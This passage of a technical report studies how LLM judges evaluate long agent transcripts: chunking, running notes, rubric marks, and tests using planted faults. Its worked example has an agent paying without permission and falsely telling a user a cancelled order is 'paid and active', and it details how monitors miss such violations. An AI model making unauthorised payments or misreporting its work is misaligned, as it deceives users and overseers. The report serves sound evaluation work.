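| 90,000–110,000 words | 22.0 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| Over 200,000 words | 20.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

Merging did slightly better than updating in every group, but there were only 30 books, and Miyazato and colleagues report no margin of error. They suggest that reading the previous summary along with the new chunk may make it harder for a model to pick out specific information. The search system, which summarised only the passages it retrieved, did worse on short books but caught up on longer ones.

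These questions are a poor test of whether notes keep a constraint stated early in a transcript. A program generated them from relationships that were central to the story or mentioned repeatedly, so a detail stated only once, like a user's spending limit, might never have become a question. The books were also out of copyright, so the model may have known some of the answers without the summaries.

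Repeated merging can also amplify facts that the model invented, according to *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025). Ou and Lapata addressed this by bringing source text back into the process. They tried replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant passages, using the passages as evidence to refine the summaries, and relying on citations. With Llama 3.1 models, adding source text consistently improved on plain merging for both legal documents and stories. This supports showing the judge, in its final call, the original steps that its notes cite.

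Models with large context windows may not need hierarchical merging or incremental updating. *CourtPressGER* (2025) tests models on turning German court decisions into press releases. It gives models such as GPT-4o whole decisions at once, but uses hierarchical merging for smaller models because incremental updating can make summaries of large documents incoherent.

Whether layers help may also depend on the question. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) compared a search that used chapter summaries with an ordinary passage search on novels of more than 200,000 tokens. Accuracy was 55.7% with chapter summaries and 56.8% with the ordinary search, a difference that could easily be chance. Chapter summaries helped with counting and interpretation, while the ordinary search was better for facts found in one place. A judge might similarly use summaries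 to see how often an agent changed its plan, but check the original text for what step 41 returned.

### Checking a summary against a long source

A summary may contain dozens of claims, and the evidence for each could be anywhere in the source. A common method is to split the source into chunks and have a model estimate how well each chunk supports a claim. The system keeps only the highest estimate. For a claim g and chunks c₁, c₂ and so on, the score is:

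score(g) = max P(cᵢ supports g), taken over all chunks i

If three chunks give 0.04, 0.91 and 0.10, the claim scores 0.91. The low scores don't count against it, because most of a long document has nothing to do with any particular claim.

Lattimer, Chen and colleagues used this method in a system called SCALE, described in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023). Earlier systems had often compared each claim with one source sentence at a time, which fails if the evidence is spread over several sentences. On television scripts averaging about 6,000 tokens, SCALE's accuracy rose sharply as chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens, and its running time fell. The researchers used 512-token chunks in their experiments, partly because SCALE's confidence scores were less reliable with chunks shorter than 400 tokens.

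*LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) scores each claim in a summary against short passages rather than the whole source. It finds the three source sentences most similar to the claim, adds the sentence before and after each, and keeps the best of the three scores. Agreement between its ranking of summaries and a human ranking, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.605 without neighbouring sentences, 0.610 with one on each side and 0.595 with two.

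Scoring every sentence in the source took about 17 times as long and lowered agreement to 0.575. Agreement may have fallen because comparing a false claim with more sentences raises the chance of a misleadingly good match. If so, a best-match rule could become less reliable as transcripts get longer.

The test had little chance of showing a benefit from wider context because the human annotators had read only short excerpts, chosen for their similarity to the claim, and would also have missed evidence elsewhere in the document. Agreement was only 0.29 on a separate set of summaries whose annotators had considered the full articles. The two sets differ in other ways, but the lower figure is a reason not to rely on the higher one.

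*MiniCheck* (2024) trained three small models to check claims. Two used chunks of about 400 tokens, cut at the ends of sentences, and the third used chunks of 500 words. The developers also changed an older checker, SummaC-ZS, to read paragraphs instead of single sentences, which made it faster and more accurate.

These sizes suited small models, and a judge shouldn't copy them. A single tool result can be longer than 1,000 tokens, and current judges can read hundreds of times that. The reason for using more than one sentence still applies, because a single step may not contain enough information to support or refute a claim.

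### Changing the wording and widening the context

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested whether automatic checkers give the same score when a summary's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They used summaries of science-fiction stories and European human-rights judgments, along with answers based on several computer-science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary and answer in seven ways, including paraphrasing, shortening, replacing words with synonyms and rewriting statements as equivalent negatives. Six checkers then scored the original and edited versions, using Bishop and colleagues' method of retrieving similar sentences.

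None of the six checkers was fully stable. UniEval's scores were unstable for equivalent negatives in all three collections. MiniCheck's scores changed little overall but were less stable for negatives, especially in the legal texts. AlignScore's scores for legal summaries dropped sharply after paraphrasing, shortening or negation. A system using one of these checkers might therefore score "the order is unpaid" and "the order has not been paid" differently. Some edits may have changed the meaning slightly, since an automatic check rather than a person confirmed that they preserved it.

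Broad claims also caused difficulty. For the stories and judgments, claims that resembled many parts of the source tended to get lower scores, probably because their evidence was spread out. For the computer-science answers, many checkers tended to give such claims higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. In a transcript, "the agent respected the user's wishes" is a broad claim, while the evidence for "step 41 returned 'unpaid'" is in one place.

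Mujahid and colleagues also varied how much text surrounded each retrieved sentence. Each cell below shows how the average score for the original summaries changed when they included two neighbouring sentences on each side instead of none.

| Checker | Court judgments | Science fiction | Computer-science answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.10 to 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| MiniCheck (7B version) | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.15 |
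| UniEval | 0.81 to 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.02 |

Most scores rose with more context. The largest gain was for AlignScore on court judgments, where an argument may run over several sentences. BARTScore hardly changed, and MiniCheck's score for the computer-science answers fell slightly.

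Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Mujahid and colleagues didn't compare them with human judgments, and none of their edits deliberately introduced a false claim. Wider context doesn't help a checker tell true claims from false ones if it raises the scores of both equally. Bishop and colleagues did compare scores with human judgments and found that widening the context had almost no effect, although their annotators had also seen only short excerpts.

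Checking a claim can also require context from the rest of the summary. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, split the summary instead of the source and had a model look for errors in each window. One-sentence windows often caused mistakes because they separated pronouns from what they referred to. For example, "she resigned" is hard to check if the woman's name is in the previous window. They settled on windows of about 30 words. Compared with checking the whole summary at once, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.41 to 0.48 for government reports and from 0.46 to 0.48 for stories.

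Another solution is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. *MiniCheck* tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite claims using the preceding sentences as context. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but none of the eight checkers became more accurate on average. The paper suggests that models can often guess what a claim refers to, particularly when the source text is about the same subject.

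Transcripts contain many references like this. A user may answer "yes, that one", and an agent may report that "it's paid and active". If a window starts with such a message, its judge may not know which booking it refers to. A safe cut point doesn't prevent this, but overlap or running notes can help.

### Why the best match can give the wrong verdict

Keeping the best match works when one piece of evidence is enough. Suppose a judge is checking the claim that the user set a spending limit. The chunk with steps 1–20 contains the limit, so the claim is true, whatever the other five chunks contain.

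The same method can miss a broken rule. In a different version of the booking, the agent pays for a hotel with permission at step 50 and for a train without permission at step 95. A judge checks the claim that the agent asked before paying. The chunk with the hotel payment supports the claim, so the claim gets a high score, and the train payment doesn't lower it.

Keeping the lowest score instead wouldn't work either. Most chunks contain no payment, so they would give the claim little support even if the agent had followed the rule throughout. The system should instead ask the judge whether the agent made a payment without permission in each chunk. One correct "yes" is enough to establish a violation, and the run gets a "no" only if every chunk does. Xu, Su and colleagues combine their windows the same way, counting a summary as correct only if every window is free of errors.

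In the original booking, the agent never pays, but the judge has to check all six chunks to confirm this. Each judge call also needs the rule from step 3 and any permission the user gave in an earlier chunk.

Questions about tool state also depend on the sequence of events. Suppose the claim is that an order is open and unpaid. Step 41 supports the claim, so it scores high against the chunk with steps 41–60. The agent cancels the order at step 88, but under the best-match rule this later evidence can't lower the score.

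Part of the problem is that checkers may not label contradictions separately. *MiniCheck* uses only "supported" and "unsupported" because contradictions are rare in its test data. The chunk with steps 61–80 doesn't mention the order and the next chunk contains its cancellation, but both would count as "unsupported". A judge needs to tell them apart, because only the cancellation changes the order's status. A judging system should therefore collect all the steps that affect the order, put them in sequence and use the latest confirmed change.

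Some claims also need evidence from more than one chunk. The cancellation and the false report are in different chunks, and taking the higher of the two chunks' scores doesn't combine their evidence. The checkers in *MiniCheck* rely on the assumption that a single document can confirm each supported claim.

Finally, a summary checker assumes its source is correct, but a transcript may include false statements. If a system searches the whole booking transcript for evidence that the order is "paid and active", the best match will be the agent's own message at step 104. To check that message, the system should search the tool results and exclude the agent's statements. Evidence of permission, however, is usually in the user's messages.

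## Do judges do better with windows or with the whole transcript?

*VitaBench* tested a judge on the same agent runs in overlapping windows and as whole transcripts, with and without a rubric, and compared the verdicts with human labels.

### Windows and rubrics in VitaBench

A typical task asks the agent to arrange a restaurant table, a delivery and a train ticket for one family trip. People wrote a rubric for each task, with items such as "restaurant within 500m". Each item counts as unmet until the judge finds it satisfied, and the run succeeds only if every item is met.

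The judge's prompt sets the windows at 10 turns, with 2 turns shared between neighbouring windows. In the paper's sample run, a turn is a single message, tool call or tool result, which is roughly what this report calls a step. A 70-turn run, roughly the average for agents without extended reasoning, needs nine judge calls. In each call, the judge receives the window, the current marks and the user's full instruction, and returns updated marks with a short justification for each.

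In the sample run, a user asks for a restaurant table near the accessible pathway. The agent's booking call, message 13, gives the restaurant, the time, the number of people and the user's ID, but no seating request. In message 17, the agent tells the user that the seating preference is "noted". With these settings, the first three windows cover messages 1–10, 9–18 and 17–26. A judge can catch the unsupported claim in the second window because it contains both messages, but the third window starts with the claim and leaves out the booking call.

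For the comparison, the developers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge runs by one agent model, GLM-4.5, on tasks that combine several services.

| Transcript | Rubric | Runs the judge passed | Verdicts matching human labels | Rubric marks matching human labels | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Yes | 20% | 95% | 88.5% | 0.828 |
| Whole | Yes | 19% | 90% | 87.6% | 0.604 |
| Windows | No | 91% | 22% | – | 0.018 |
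| Whole | No | 82% | 32% | – | 0.067 |

The last column is Cohen's κ (kappa), which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most runs failed. The paper doesn't state how many runs the human annotators passed, but a pass rate of 15% reproduces the κ in the first row. Chance agreement would then be 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71, and κ would be (0.95 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.83. At that pass rate, a judge that failed every run without reading it would match the human labels 85% of the time, but its κ would be 0.

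The rubric made far more difference than splitting the transcript into windows. Adding it raised accuracy by 73 percentage points for the windowed judge and 58 points for the judge with the whole transcript. Without it, both judges passed nearly everything, and the windowed judge did worse, even though it had a separate memory to carry context between windows.

With the rubric, windows raised accuracy by five points. If the test used one run for each of the 100 tasks of this kind, as seems likely from the round percentages, that is a difference of five runs. Even if the judges disagreed on only five runs and the windowed judge was right on all of them, chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The gap in κ looks larger, but the second row may contain a small error, because a human pass rate of 15% would give 0.65 there instead of 0.604. On individual rubric items, windows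 improved accuracy by less than one point.

Verdicts can be more accurate than the marks behind them because the score is all-or-nothing. If an agent misses three items and the judge wrongly credits one, the run still fails, which is the correct verdict. A team that wants to know which items an agent missed should therefore give more weight to the 88.5% than to the 95%.

Besides getting shorter inputs, the windowed judge considered every item about nine times instead of once and could build on marks from earlier calls. The developers didn't vary the overlap or the carried marks separately, so any of these differences could explain the gain. They attribute the gain to the judge's limited ability to handle long contexts, which may be less of a problem for newer models. *VitaBench* moved to newer judge models in January 2026, but the release notes don't include a new comparison.

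The test also provides little evidence about constraints set early in a conversation, because every window came with the complete instruction, including requirements that the simulated user revealed only gradually. A judge of real transcripts has no such document unless someone extracts the user's requirements first. Judges given windows without it could do much worse.

### Marks that stay and marks that can be withdrawn

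*VitaBench* describes a satisfied item as "permanently marked", but its prompt allows the judge to withdraw a mark if the agent "overturned a previous correct conclusion" in the current window. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

A truly permanent mark would get the booking wrong, just as the best-match rule would. Once step 41 satisfies the item "the agent places an order", the cancellation at step 88 can't change the mark, so the run could pass this item even though the user has no booking.

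"Never spend more than 500 yuan" is harder to judge, because the agent could break the limit at any time. If the first judge call marks the requirement as satisfied because the agent hasn't spent anything yet, a payment of 700 yuan at step 95 would come too late to change the mark. If each call instead requires proof that the limit was never broken, an agent that respected it throughout would still fail, because each call reads only part of the run.

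Permanent marks also preserve the judge's own mistakes. These mistakes add up across windows, as false alarms do, so a 2% chance per window of wrongly crediting an unmet item becomes a 17% chance over nine windows. The exception in the prompt doesn't help, because it covers only conclusions that were correct when the judge reached them.

The results for windows with the rubric fit this pattern. If the human annotators passed 15% of runs, the judge passed 20%, and every disagreement was a run that the judge wrongly passed, the two would disagree on only 5% of runs. But a judge that was too lenient would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that permanent marks were the cause.

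A judging system can avoid these problems by sorting rubric items into three types before judging starts.

| Type of item | Example | Initial mark | What changes the mark | When the mark is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Show the user at least two hotels | Unmet | The event happens | When the event happens |
| State | An order is in place at the end | Unmet | A tool result confirms a change | After the last step |
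| Limit | Never spend more than 500 yuan | Unbroken | The agent breaks the limit | At the first violation or after the last step |

For a state item, the latest confirmed change decides the mark. A judge call can change the mark only by citing a tool result that comes after the step supporting the current mark. If a window contains nothing about the order, the mark stays as it is. This prevents a later call from withdrawing a correct mark just because the evidence is in another window, and prevents an older result repeated in an overlap from overriding a newer one.

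Under this rule, the judge marks the booking's "an order is in place" condition as met at step 41 and withdraws the mark at step 89, where the tool confirms the cancellation. The agent's claim at step 104 can't restore the mark because a message from the agent isn't a tool result. The judge keeps the spending limit as "unbroken" until the last window and only then counts it as met. If the limit covers total spending, the judge also needs a running total, because two payments of 300 yuan in different windows would each look acceptable.

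Agents often repair their own mistakes, so a judge that keeps a record of mistakes needs to update it. For *TrajDebug* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined 50 failed runs and found 331 mistakes besides the decisive error in each run. The agent later repaired 61.9% of these mistakes, while 31.4% persisted to the end and 6.6% remained but had no effect. Without updates, much of the record would be out of date when the judge gave its verdict on the final result.

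Even people find it hard to decide whether a mistake has been resolved. The three annotators' agreement on this question was only 0.378, measured by a version of κ for more than two raters. Qi and colleagues' automated method treats a mistake as resolved only if a later step returns to the same matter and provides evidence that the judge can quote. When they removed the stage that tracks this, the method's average accuracy at finding the decisive error fell from 38.6% to 31.3% across two sets of runs. This supports keeping marks open to revision, though the marks in that test recorded errors rather than satisfied requirements.

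### One call for the whole run

About a year after *VitaBench*, researchers at NVIDIA developing a judge for *OSWorld-Pro* moved in the opposite direction, from very small pieces to the whole run in one call. In a typical task, an agent builds a spreadsheet, then writes a report and makes slides from it. Tasks average about nine subgoals, each depending on the one before. For every step, the judge has to decide which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

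The first design used a separate call for every combination of step and subgoal. Runs average 55 steps, each with a screenshot, some reasoning and an action, so this takes about 500 calls just to identify which subgoals the agent was working on. The calls can run in parallel, but none of them can use the order of the subgoals.

The second design went through the steps in order and gave each call the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. The agent could then stay on the same subgoal or move to the next. This needed far fewer calls, but they had to run one after another, which was slow. The researchers noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from earlier calls, so they put all the steps and screenshots into a single request.

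The reasons they give for each change are the number of calls, the delay or the repeated information, and they report no accuracy figures for the first two designs. Reading the whole run was more convenient, but without those figures we can't tell whether it was also more accurate than judging step by step with carried labels.

The final judge can be compared with people, however. The best model was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

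| What was judged | Best judge | Independent human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent ever completed the subgoal | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Which subgoal a step targeted | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether a step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Whether a step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the subgoal was feasible at that step | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The first row gives the percentage of subgoals on which the judge or reviewer matched the annotators. The other rows give macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer so that a rare "no" counts as much as a common "yes". In the first row, the judge matched the annotators nearly as often as the human reviewers did. The annotators counted 65% of subgoals as completed, so a judge that always answered "completed" would have scored about 65. If GPT-5.6 Sol answered "completed" at the same rate as the annotators, its κ would be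 about 0.87.

The judge did much worse on feasibility. Annotators labelled the targeted subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in only 5.1%. The researchers suspect that feasibility is more subjective. For example, a menu option may seem to be missing until the agent opens the right submenu. But independent reviewers agreed closely with the annotators, so subjectivity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The judge had this problem even with access to the entire run, and nobody tested whether windows would have helped.

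The amount of reasoning also made a large difference. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the annotators on 83.8% of subgoals instead of 94.1%. The model read the same whole transcripts in both cases, so if a judge struggles with whole transcripts, it makes sense to try a higher reasoning setting before splitting them. Most of the cost came from reading the input, so turning reasoning off only lowered the cost of judging all 305 runs from about $250 at the highest setting to $189.

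*OSWorld-Pro* also uses a permanent mark. A subgoal counts as completed if it is labelled completed at any step, so saving a file would still count even if the agent later deleted it. The annotator guidelines partly address this by counting only the final attempt when an agent restarts or changes its method, but the judge's prompt doesn't include that instruction. The first row of the table applies the same rule to people and judges, so close agreement there doesn't show that the rule gives the right answer.

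The two studies differ in their judges, their transcripts and what they count as agreement, so their figures of 95% and 94.1% aren't comparable. But the newer result weakens the case for using windows by default. A strong current model can read a run of about 145,000 tokens in one call and judge which subgoals the agent completed almost as consistently as people do. If a transcript fits in one call, having the judge read all of it with a detailed rubric is a reasonable starting point.

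### Does judging get worse with length?

Qi and colleagues also found that judges are worse at locating the decisive error in longer runs. The share of runs in which existing methods identified the exact step fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on the longest. The share for their own method, TrajDebug, fell less and stayed above 20%.

Some of this decline would occur even if judges read long inputs perfectly, because a longer run has more steps to choose from and usually more mistakes that could be taken for the decisive one. The 50 runs the annotators examined averaged 7.6 mistakes each, and the number rose with length.

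People also find long runs harder to judge. On customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, annotators agreed on the decisive step with a multi-rater κ of 0.91. On coding runs, which averaged 120 steps, κ was 0.67, even after excluding runs on which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. The two kinds of run also differ in ways other than length, so length may not explain the whole gap.

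For the models that received a single direct prompt, the prompting method also cut off text beyond a fixed limit. On long runs, these models may have missed the decisive step because the relevant text was missing. The low scores are therefore poor evidence about judges that receive the whole transcript.

### Shortening the transcript by degrees

TrajDebug keeps more detail for nearby steps than for distant ones. A model prepares three versions of each step, with at most 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. The longest keeps the original instruction, action and result, along with relevant reasoning. The middle version summarises the action and what it changed, and the shortest records rough progress, important names and unfinished commitments.

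When checking a step for a mistake, the judge receives that step and the two before it in the longest version, the three before those in the middle version, and everything earlier in the shortest. At step 120, the steps total at most 81,000 characters, compared with 360,000 if all of them were in the longest version. The judge also receives the full task instruction.

To test this scheme, Qi and colleagues replaced it with plain truncation and kept the rest of their method.

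| Method | Customer service | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajDebug with graded compression | 52.8% | 24.4% | 38.6% |
| TrajDebug with truncation | 20.0% | 15.1% | 17.6% |
| Same model, direct prompt with truncation | 42.8% | 17.4% | 30.1% |

Truncation lowered TrajDebug's score by 21 percentage points on average. The same model with a simple prompt and truncated text scored 30.1% (last row), so the drop must depend on how truncation interacts with the rest of TrajDebug's method. TrajDebug discards any suspected mistake unless it can quote both the faulty statement and the evidence against it. Truncation probably removes some of the text it needs to quote, so it discards correct suspicions that a simpler prompt would have kept.

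The loss was also larger on the customer-service runs, which are about a quarter as long as the coding runs. If the main problem were missing history from very long transcripts, the coding runs would more likely have shown the larger loss, although their accuracy was already so low that it had less room to fall. The test is good evidence that a judge that must quote its evidence needs the original wording, but weaker evidence about how much truncation would harm other judges.

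TrajDebug also checks each step separately, so it needs many calls. LiteTrajEval, the system described in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, shortens the whole transcript to 50,000 characters and judges it in a single call. A program does all the shortening, using rules that a model helped write based on earlier runs.

The program first labels each step "ok", "warning" or "error" based on patterns in its output. It then compacts structured data and replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier copy. If the transcript is still too long, the program shortens "ok" outputs first, then warnings, then errors. It tries to keep a minimum length for each type.

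Within each type, the program shortens the longest outputs first. Suppose three "ok" outputs have 10,000, 6,000 and 500 characters, and there is room for 9,500. It cuts the first to 6,000, then cuts both long outputs to 4,500, and leaves the short one alone. Within a long output, it selects passages that relate to the task and the step's input, and avoids near-repeats.

The developers compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues that logs rule violations for a judge. Both systems used GPT-5-mini on failed runs in which people had labelled the failures. One set of runs came from Magentic-One, a general-purpose system of several agents, and the other came from customer service for an online shop.

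| Runs | System | Runs with a failure reported | Labelled failures located within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | AgentRx | 43 of 44 | 35 of 77 |
| Magentic-One | LiteTrajEval | 43 of 44 | 64 of 77 |
| Online shop | AgentRx | 25 of 29 | 16 of 27 |
| Online shop | LiteTrajEval | 26 of 29 | 23 of 28 |

The last column covers only runs in which the system reported a failure. LiteTrajEval was also cheaper, at $0.42 for all 73 runs compared with $2.46 for AgentRx, and averaged 24 seconds per run instead of several minutes.

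These results show that one call on a shortened transcript can work well, but they don't isolate the effect of shortening. The developers ran AgentRx in a configuration chosen to minimise cost, and the two systems use different prompts. The developers also didn't test the same judge on uncut transcripts. The online-shop runs averaged about 36,000 characters, so most of them probably fitted the limit without further trimming. The Magentic-One runs are a better test because they averaged about 83,000 characters.

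The scoring may also favour a system that reports more steps. A labelled failure counts as located if any reported step is close enough, and there is no penalty for reporting wrong steps. In the paper's worked example, LiteTrajEval reports three steps and AgentRx reports one. All the runs had failed, so the test doesn't measure how often either system would report a failure in a successful run.

That worked example resembles the booking. A user wants to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop's system can cancel only whole orders. The agent asks the user to confirm cancelling the hose, then cancels the whole order. LiteTrajEval identifies the misleading question, the cancellation and the agent's later report. AgentRx instead flags an earlier step where the agent replied to the user and called a tool in the same message.

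The cancellation went through normally, so the tool returned no error. A program that decides what to keep by looking for warnings and errors can miss a step like this. On the online-shop runs, the status rules alone flagged only 9 of the 29 failures. In the booking, the order record at step 41 would probably count as "ok" too, so if it were long, the program would shorten it before any error message. The word "unpaid" would then be kept only if the program marked that passage as relevant. The user's spending limit at step 3 is safer, because the message is short and the program shortens the longest outputs first.

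## How can one test whether the cuts changed the verdict?

Teams usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, as *VitaBench* does. A disagreement doesn't show whether the cuts, the notes or the judge's reading caused the error. Even if the verdicts mostly match the labels, the cuts may still make the judge miss an important kind of violation.

### Why overall agreement isn't enough

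Suppose people have labelled 200 transcripts. The agent broke no rule in 150 of them and broke a rule in the other 50. In 40 of those 50, the evidence is in neighbouring steps. In the remaining 10, it is in steps far apart, such as an early spending limit and a late payment. The results for the two judges below are invented.

| | Separate chunks | Chunks with running notes |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, evidence close together | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
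| Violations found, evidence far apart | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Clean runs wrongly flagged | 3 of 150 | 11 of 150 |
| Verdicts matching human labels | 92.5% | 92% |
| κ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The judge given separate chunks misses every violation that depends on distant steps, yet it matches the human labels slightly more often. Correcting for chance agreement with κ doesn't reveal the problem either. The results need to show the detection rate for these violations separately. Ten examples are too few to estimate it, since finding nine of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

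Real judges also do worse on this kind of question. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, three annotators labelled each of 200 instances. Judges agreed strongly with them on file reading, damage to the environment and exhausted resources, but struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking its actions from start to end.

### Moving the cuts

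A team can move every cut by half a window, judge the same transcripts again and count the verdicts that change. A judge can also give different verdicts on identical text, so the team can rerun it with the original cuts and subtract the number of verdicts that change then. If 14 of 200 verdicts change after moving the cuts and 6 change after rerunning, moving the cuts accounts for about 4 percentage points. With only 200 transcripts, the margin of error is also about 4 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

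No published study appears to have tried this test on a transcript judge. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used the same subtraction in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* to measure the effect of rewording the safety policy without changing its meaning, while keeping each agent run fixed. After subtracting the changes seen in identical reruns, they found that rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, though a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no excess changes.

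Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran judges at temperature zero, the setting meant to make answers repeatable, and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns. Those judges compared short answers, and a judge with running notes may change its verdicts more often because a small change in one call's notes can affect every later call.

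Both sets of runs should also use the same version of the software that runs the model. When Mohammadi reran one judge on a newer version, only 289 of 400 verdicts stayed the same, even though the model and the prompt's wording hadn't changed.

Subtraction becomes misleading when a judge is very noisy. Suppose two identical runs disagree on a share n of transcripts, and moving the cuts independently reverses the judge's usual verdict on a share e. Some reversals and random changes then cancel out, so the measured effect is:

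(e + n − 2en) − n = e(1 − 2n)

If n is 3%, the measured effect is close to the true one, but if n is 30%, a true effect of 10 points looks like 4. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) give an extreme example from rating summaries. One DeepSeek judge repeated its rating for 63.0% of items when the instruction was identical and 62.8% when it was reworded. The 0.2-point difference makes the judge look unaffected by wording, but it changed more than a third of its ratings even when the instruction was identical. They don't interpret results from judges that repeat their own verdicts less than 90% of the time. The same rule is sensible for testing moved cuts.

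A stable verdict can also be wrong. In the booking, moving the cuts by half a window puts them after steps 10, 30, 50 and so on. The order call and its result now share a chunk, but the cancellation at step 88 and the false report at step 104 are still in different chunks. The judge may answer "no violation" both times, and the test would miss the error. Randomly placed cuts have only a 20% chance of leaving those two steps in the same chunk, so it helps to try several positions.

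### Moving the constraint further away

A team can plant violations to test whether the judge misses some however the transcript is cut. Suppose an agent pays 700 yuan at step 110 of a 120-step run. The team makes versions in which the user sets a 500-yuan limit 5, 10, 20, 40 or 100 steps before the payment, and plots how often the judge flags the payment at each distance. Each version needs a control that is identical except that the limit is 1,000 yuan, so the payment is allowed. Subtracting the share of controls flagged corrects for a judge that tends to flag large payments whatever the limit.

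If the judge reads perfectly, 20-step windows should give roughly these results, averaged over cut positions. The last column assumes each handover keeps the limit with probability 0.95.

| Steps between limit and payment | Separate chunks | Overlap of 5 steps | Separate chunks with running notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% | 98% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
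| 100 | 0% | 0% | 77% |

A sharp fall near the window length suggests that the cuts are causing the misses, while a slow decline suggests that the notes are. If the judge misses many violations even at a distance of five steps, most of those misses have another cause.

The distance test is a proposal too, but Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* provides a published way to plant the faults. Its program makes one edit to a correct run, such as removing the eligibility check before a refund, then replays the tool calls so that the later results remain consistent. It plants 50 faults of each of six types. The main score is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their clean originals flagged. One small model caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its score was about zero.

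In a later experiment with 141 clean runs, Mohammadi varied both the text given to a 14-billion-parameter judge and its instructions. The last column covers faults that did not change the agent's final reply.

| What the judge read | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply | Judge the reply | 32 of 141 | 0.00 |
| Request and final reply | Check each step | 22 of 141 | −0.01 |
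| All steps | Judge the reply | 0 of 141 | 0.69 |
| All steps | Check each step | 0 of 141 | 1.00 |

The instruction made a large difference even when the judge had every step, so a team comparing ways to cut transcripts should keep the prompt the same.

The judge was much weaker at checking the reply itself. In the first experiment, the program added one of four invented statements to the end of a reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge that checked every step caught one statement, about a voucher, all 8 times. It caught one of the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. These runs were about six steps long, so a judge could miss the false report about the booking even without any cuts.

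Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. The judge flagged 44 of 50 runs in which the program had made the agent stop too early, but only 6 of 13 in which a real agent had done so. The test is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting detection rates in use. Finding no false alarms in 100 clean runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's flags could be wrong.

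Some planted runs should have the user withdraw a rule. *CompliBench* (2026), which tests judges on rule violations in dialogues, reports that a judge still penalised later steps for ignoring a requirement that an earlier step had removed.

### Replacing the notes with correct ones

When a judge with running notes misses a violation, the notes may have lacked the necessary fact, or the judge may have overlooked it. A team can tell which by rerunning the final call with correct notes. Suppose a judge finds 18 of 40 planted violations with its own notes and 31 with correct ones. About 13 of the 22 misses are due to bad notes, and the other 9 to the judge overlooking facts in the notes. The correct notes should have the same format as the judge's own and a similar length, and contain only facts. They can include "Order 7731 cancelled (steps 88–89)" but not "the final report may be false", which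 gives away the answer.

Researchers have published versions of this test for agents' memories, though apparently not for judges' notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) compares an agent that uses its own memory with one that receives the original passages containing the answer. If the memory has no search step, as with running notes, a fact missing from its text counts as a writing error, and a fact that is present but that the agent overlooks counts as a reading error. *MemTrace* (2026) divides writing errors by whether the system never recorded the fact, lost or damaged it in an update, or deleted it. A team can tell these cases apart by checking each version of the notes in order.

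*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems with 2,496 questions about 208 agent runs, including web browsing, games and software repair. Each system read a run once, and a model then answered the questions from the resulting memory. All the results below use Qwen3-32B.

| What the model used | All questions | Questions about changing state |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, with the middle removed if it was too long | 51.8% | 49.0% |
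| Summaries of overlapping chunks (MemoryBank) | 34.0% | 30.1% |
| Running notes (MemAgent) | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Graph of states and causes, with search tools (AMA-Agent) | 57.2% | 53.1% |

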